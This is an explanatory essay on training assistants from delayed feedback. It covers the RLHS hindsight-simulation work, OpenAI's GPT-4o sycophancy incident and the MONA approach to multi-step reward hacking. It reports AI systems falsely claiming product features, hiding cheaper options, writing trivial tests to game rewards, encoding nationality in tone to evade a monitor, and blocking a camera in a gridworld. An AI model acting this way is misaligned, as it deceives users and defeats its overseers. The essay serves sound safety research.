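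As agents take on longer tasks, the wait for feedback will grow again. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return only every few hours or less often, and to judge a finished result instead of a single edit. They think this feedback will be clearer but scarcer, and their method needs large batches because the signal from users is noisy. The support company could copy the five-hour cycle but not the volume. It has 10,000 conversations a month, and Cursor Tab, with more than 400 million requests a day, handles that many requests in about two seconds.

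## Do people judge better after seeing the consequences, and is it safe to train on that?

The support company could ask for a rating at the end of every chat instead of two weeks later. It would probably get more ratings, and they would arrive while the rated assistant was still in use. But a customer who hasn't seen her bill has to guess how the advice will turn out, and her guess depends on what the assistant has just told her.

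### What an instant rating measures

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge unfinished behaviour by imagining where it will probably lead. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues explain why this causes trouble when an AI system can influence what people imagine. They compare two averages of U, the benefit that the person eventually gets:

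$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathrm{E}_{s \,\sim\, \text{person's beliefs}}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathrm{E}_{s \,\sim\, \text{world model}}[U(s)]$$

Here s is the state of the world, including whether the contract has an exit fee. The foresight value averages over what the person believes after the conversation. The hindsight value averages over what a *world model* predicts will happen. The world model doesn't rely on the assistant's claims, so the conversation affects the hindsight value only through what the person decides to do.

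Suppose a customer's eventual rating will be 0.9 if cancelling is free and 0.3 if she has to pay a fee. Before the chat she thinks the two are equally likely, so her forecast is 0.6. The assistant falsely assures her that cancelling is free, which makes her 95 per cent sure of it and raises her forecast to 0.87. She still has to pay the fee, so the hindsight value of cancelling is 0.3. Training on instant ratings would give the assistant an extra 0.27 for the false assurance, even though it doesn't help the customer.

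### Simulating the consequences

Letting people suffer from bad advice to collect better ratings would be slow and hard to justify, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences in a method they call *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*. A language model plays a customer who asks a shopping chatbot about three products and then buys one or none. The simulated customer finds out from the world model whether the purchase has the feature the customer needed, and only then says which of two chatbots gave better service. The researchers train the chatbot on these comparisons with PPO or DPO.

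The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, which the customer couldn't. The researchers trained chatbots with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 10,000 comparisons for each task, and a 70-billion-parameter model played both the customer and the world model. They scored the customer's true utility as −1 for a product without the required feature and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. These are the results for the smaller chatbot, trained with PPO, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1:

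| Feedback in training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Instant | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With instant feedback, the chatbot learned to claim features that the products didn't have. Its ratings were almost perfect, but customers would have been better off buying nothing. A chatbot trained with DPO on the same kind of feedback did less damage, with a true utility of −0.51.

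Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the world model matter less than mistakes in a person's forecast, because the chatbot can influence the forecast but not the world model. The chatbot can still benefit from the world model's mistakes. For example, a simulator that left out exit fees would make the wrong advice look good, as would a surrogate index that misses the bill.

It also has to look far enough ahead. If the reward at each step can vary by at most R, a simulation that stops after N steps misjudges the difference between two policies by at most

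$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}R}{1-\gamma}$$

With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 without hindsight and 0.05 after 50 steps of hindsight. With γ = 0.99, it is still 60 after 50 steps. The guarantee is therefore reassuring only when later consequences are heavily discounted, but an exit fee is just as large if it is charged in the second week.

### Two hundred shoppers

The researchers also tested two chatbots, one trained on instant feedback and the other on simulated hindsight, with 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a shopping requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, questioned one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy, and immediately rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

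| | Instant feedback (ordinary RLHF) | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The two chatbots got nearly equal first ratings, so a company comparing them by those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest one. First ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the honest chatbot, presumably because its customers had accurate information, but not for the chatbot trained on instant feedback.

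This is good evidence that people can change their minds once they know the outcome, but the test made that easy. The participants chose from scripted questions and received prepared answers. The researchers assigned them a need to shop for and told them truthfully whether the product met it, all in about five minutes. Outside the study, a customer charged an exit fee has to notice it on her bill, remember the chat, and connect the two.

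No people supplied feedback during training. In a separate check, the simulated customer's preference matched the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested. Ten scenarios is a small sample, and a judge that agreed with the majority only three quarters of the time would still match all ten in about one of every 18 such checks.

### When ChatGPT became a flatterer

OpenAI ran into the problem with instant ratings on a far larger scale in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour agreeable answers. The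 company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before release, automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

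A few days earlier, in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. We can't tell from the incident how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was only that each change may have contributed. But the incident does show that a comparison between versions can repeat a mistake made in training if the comparison and the training both rely on users' immediate reactions.

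Later evidence from another chatbot fits this pattern, with an important exception. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, by whether they could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Claude might, for instance, confirm a conspiracy theory or write every message in a romantic dispute. Conversations with this potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

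The share was below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, such as by sending a message the assistant had written and then regretting it. This looks like the drop in the shopping study, but it compares different conversations rather than one person's earlier and later ratings. The researchers also often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, so the category partly selects for low ratings. Anthropic adds that people who leave ratings may not be typical users.

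The exception was users who had adopted false beliefs. They still rated their conversations more favourably than average, even when they seemed to have acted on those beliefs. Waiting can correct a rating only if the person finds out that something went wrong.

### What hindsight leaves out

A chatbot trained on simulated hindsight can still mislead customers about the products they don't buy. In one example from *RLHS*, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot said that the $950 one was the only suitable option, and the customer bought it. Its racks were adjustable, so the simulated outcome gave the customer no reason to complain. By the paper's measure, the customer's utility was 0.81 instead of 1. *RLHS* acknowledges that revealing the outcome only for the purchased product can still reward a chatbot for hiding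 the alternatives.

Late ratings reflect the person as well as the advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with health, work or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95 per cent answered a second survey. Those who had followed the chatbot's advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't.

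The difference was just as large in the hobby group, so it doesn't show that the advice was good. Personal advice also brought no lasting gain in well-being over talking about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. A company that trained on such ratings could therefore reward its assistant for talking to motivated customers rather than for advising them well. Measuring well-being right after the conversation was no better. It was slightly lower in the advice group than in the hobby group at that point, but the gap had gone by the second survey.

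Luck affects late ratings too, but it averages out over many conversations, as in Alice's football matches. *Hindsight bias*, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once you know it, doesn't average out. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war. Those who knew how it had ended rated that ending as more likely than others did, even when asked to answer as if they didn't know. A related tendency, *outcome bias*, affects how people judge decisions. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found in 1988 that people thought better of a doctor's decision to operate if the patient survived than if he died, although the risks had been the same.

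Suppose a flexible tariff saves 95 per cent of customers £60 a year and costs the rest £40 extra, while a fixed tariff changes nothing. The flexible tariff saves customers £55 on average, so it is the better recommendation. Customers who save money rate the assistant 0.9, and those who lose money rate it 0 because it "should have known". Customers on the fixed tariff have nothing to regret and rate it 0.88. Recommending the flexible tariff therefore earns an average rating of 0.855, and the assistant will learn to recommend the fixed tariff however much data it gets.

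### Plans that nobody approved

Perhaps the company could correct for all this, for instance by asking customers about specific facts instead of their satisfaction. Credit assignment would still make training on late outcomes risky, because rewarding every action that contributed to a good outcome can reinforce a plan that no person would have approved.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines *reward hacking* as getting a high reward through behaviour that the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. The hacking is *multi-step* if it needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

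The support assistant might falsely say at turn 3 that cancelling is free, then suggest at turn 12 ending the contract next month, which would delay the bill until after the survey. The false promise alone leads to a rating of 0.3, and the later date alone doesn't raise the rating, but together they lead to 0.9. An algorithm that assigns credit well will reinforce both turns, and a longer wait before the survey would only change which date the assistant has to suggest.

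A supervisor who read the transcript might catch the false promise but see nothing wrong with turn 12. Farquhar and colleagues worry most about future systems whose plans people can't follow at all. Their example is move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. A surprising plan that wins at Go is a good plan because the game's reward is perfectly specified, but when people's ratings are the reward, such a plan may score well only because of a flaw in the ratings.

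### Approving one step at a time

Their remedy, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), stops rewards from flowing back to earlier steps. The agent learns to choose the action with the highest value of

$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent has a discount factor of zero, as in TAMER, and any long-term planning has to come through the overseer's approval. In the support example, a supervisor who knew the contract terms would mark down the false promise at turn 3. The suggestion at turn 12 would earn whatever she thought it was worth to the customer, and the survey would have no effect on either. Because she judges before anyone knows the outcome, hindsight bias can't affect her either.

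Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three small settings. In the two that used language models, they gave MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning the same rewards for each step to isolate the effect of short-sightedness.

In the first setting, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, but not for tests that covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, such as tests that all had the same expected answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

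In the second setting, a loan decision, the model rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor flagged almost nothing. The model had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It described one teacher's finances favourably if she was Welsh and sceptically if she was English, though the figures were identical. With MONA, the model didn't use nationality and scored about as well as is possible without it.

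The short horizon seems to account for this result, and the monitor contributed little. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and the results were much the same.

The third setting was a grid in which an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera and push in a second box. If the honest solution takes 10 steps, it earns 0.90, while a 25-step version of the trick earns 1.75. Agents that looked far enough ahead learned the trick, and fully short-sighted ones with a good overseer didn't. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's estimates, agents had to look further ahead to complete the task, but even with a lot of noise, agents with some horizons behaved well and didn't use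 the trick.

### What MONA costs

An agent trained this way doesn't try to maximise the total reward, so almost by definition it will collect less of the measured reward. This helps when the extra reward would have come from cheating, but hurts when it would have come from a good idea that the overseer didn't understand. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have found AlphaGo's move. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they prefer better monitoring. They present it as preparation for much more capable systems.

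The overseer also has to judge every step. At 10,000 conversations a month with 20 turns each, the support company would need 200,000 judgements instead of a few hundred survey answers, so in practice it would have to train a model to make most of them.

MONA does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step, because it removes only the incentive to prepare for future rewards. In the programming task, a model could still write code that merely looks up the expected answers. MONA also wouldn't prevent a flattering reply, or the wrong advice at turn 3 if the overseer believes it, since each is a single step. The agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the current step.

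### Where the two proposals conflict

Farquhar and colleagues agree that hindsight simulation addresses flattery, but they think it is safer to have future systems rely on foresight and to fix single-step problems in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools for checking answers. Hindsight simulation gives the overseer information about outcomes to improve the judgement, whereas MONA withholds that information to protect the agent's training.

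They have some evidence that simulated outcomes are dangerous. In the loan task, they replaced the overseer's judgement of the rewritten application with the outcome of a frozen model's decision. The agent still learned one step at a time, but it went back to hiding hints about nationality in its tone, because the frozen model used these hints to make more profitable decisions. A simulated customer could respond to hints in the same way.

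The risk grows gradually as approval comes to depend on what the agent actually achieves. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of designs, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| Basis for approving a step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Would it help the overseer finish the task personally? | Excludes plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Does it look useful if the agent continues? | The overseer has to see why it helps |
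| Does a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, expect it to pay off? | The forecaster may foresee a successful trick and not mention it |
| Does it pay off when the overseer finishes the task in a simulation? | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| Does it pay off when the agent finishes the task in a simulation? | Rewards any trick that works in the simulation |
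| Does it pay off in reality? | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

Their main experiments with language models used the second design. Hindsight simulation is closest to the fourth and fifth designs, with a simulated customer making the final decision. But in Liang and colleagues' published examples, the chatbot gives only one substantial answer before the customer decides. That leaves little room for a plan over several steps, so their good results for single answers stand despite the objection but don't answer it.

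### Teaching the overseer instead of the assistant

The proposals are more compatible if late outcomes train the overseer and the overseer trains the assistant. The support company could show its supervisors what happened after old chats. They would learn that customers who are told "you can cancel for free" often come back with a bill, and would then give such messages lower scores the day they are sent. The customer's rating would improve the supervisors' forecasts without rewarding any particular turn.

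Replacing the supervisors with a model can remove the protection. Suppose the company trains a model to predict the two-week rating from the conversation so far, and keeps updating it with the assistant's latest conversations. ArCHer essentially does this when it trains each message against such a model, so late rewards would again reach earlier turns. Once enough customers had heard the false promise, postponed the end of their contract and rated the conversation 0.9, the model would predict a high rating for the postponement. Soon it would also predict a high rating for the promise, and the assistant would learn the trick step by step because each step was rewarded.

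To prevent this, the company could train the overseer only on conversations handled by human staff or an older assistant, and leave it unchanged while the new assistant learns. The overseer might still misjudge the new assistant's messages, but it couldn't learn from the new assistant's successful tricks. It would also become outdated when tariffs changed. Alternatively, people could review what the overseer had learned from new outcomes and accept a change only if they could explain why it helped customers. That would be slower and would exclude useful discoveries that nobody could explain.

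There is little experimental evidence on learned overseers of this kind. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect overseer in the grid task with two simple classifiers. One predicted whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted whether it belonged to the trick. The reward was the difference between their predictions. In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. In the original researchers' data, the rate with a perfect overseer was 99.9 per cent.

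Those percentages aren't a fair comparison, because the best run had 1,536 training steps and the original experiments had about a million. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating may only mean that the overseer's signal was too weak to learn from. The classifiers also learned from examples of the trick, and the support company would have examples only of tricks it had already discovered.
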